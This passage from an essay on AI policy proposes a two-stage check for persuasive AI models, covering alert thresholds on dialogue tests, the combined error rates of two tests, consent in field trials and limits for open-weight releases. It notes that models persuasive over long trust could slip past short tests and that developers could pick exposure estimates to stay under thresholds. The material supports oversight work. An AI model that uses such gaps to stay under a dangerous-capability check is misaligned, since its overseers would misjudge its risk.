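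If nearly every current model crosses the alert threshold, the first stage needs another trigger to remain useful. That trigger could be a change in dialogue test scores since the last field trial. For example, if the model in that trial scored 20 points, a score of 25 from a later model could prompt a new trial.

Requiring a model to fail two tests before it is flagged reduces false alarms but also misses more of the dangerous ones. Suppose each test would catch 80 per cent of dangerous models and wrongly flag 20 per cent of safe ones, and that their errors are independent. Together, the tests would flag only 4 per cent of safe models but catch just 64 per cent of dangerous ones. If a lower alert threshold raised the first test's rates to 95 per cent of dangerous models and 60 per cent of safe ones, the two tests together would catch 76 per cent of dangerous models and flag 12 per cent of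 safe ones. This is a good reason to set the alert threshold low, as long as crossing it leads only to further checks and safeguards that are easy to apply.

The first test would still miss a model that is unpersuasive in a ten-minute argument but very persuasive to someone who has trusted it for a year. Audits and misuse monitoring should therefore continue for models that pass. Outsiders would also need access to usage data, because otherwise a developer could choose an exposure estimate that keeps its model below the threshold.

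Asking for consent limits what the second stage can measure, because participants who have been warned may be more guarded than ordinary users. But a company that tested persuasion on customers without warning them would commit the same offence as the Zurich researchers did on Reddit, on a much larger scale.

Timing is the hardest problem, because a model may be out of date before its field trial ends. A developer could begin with a limited release and run the trial among those users, since Google DeepMind's framework treats small, private deployments as less risky than public ones. Once a model's weights are published, nobody can recall them if a later trial goes badly, so decisions about open models have to rely more on laboratory results and use a lower threshold.
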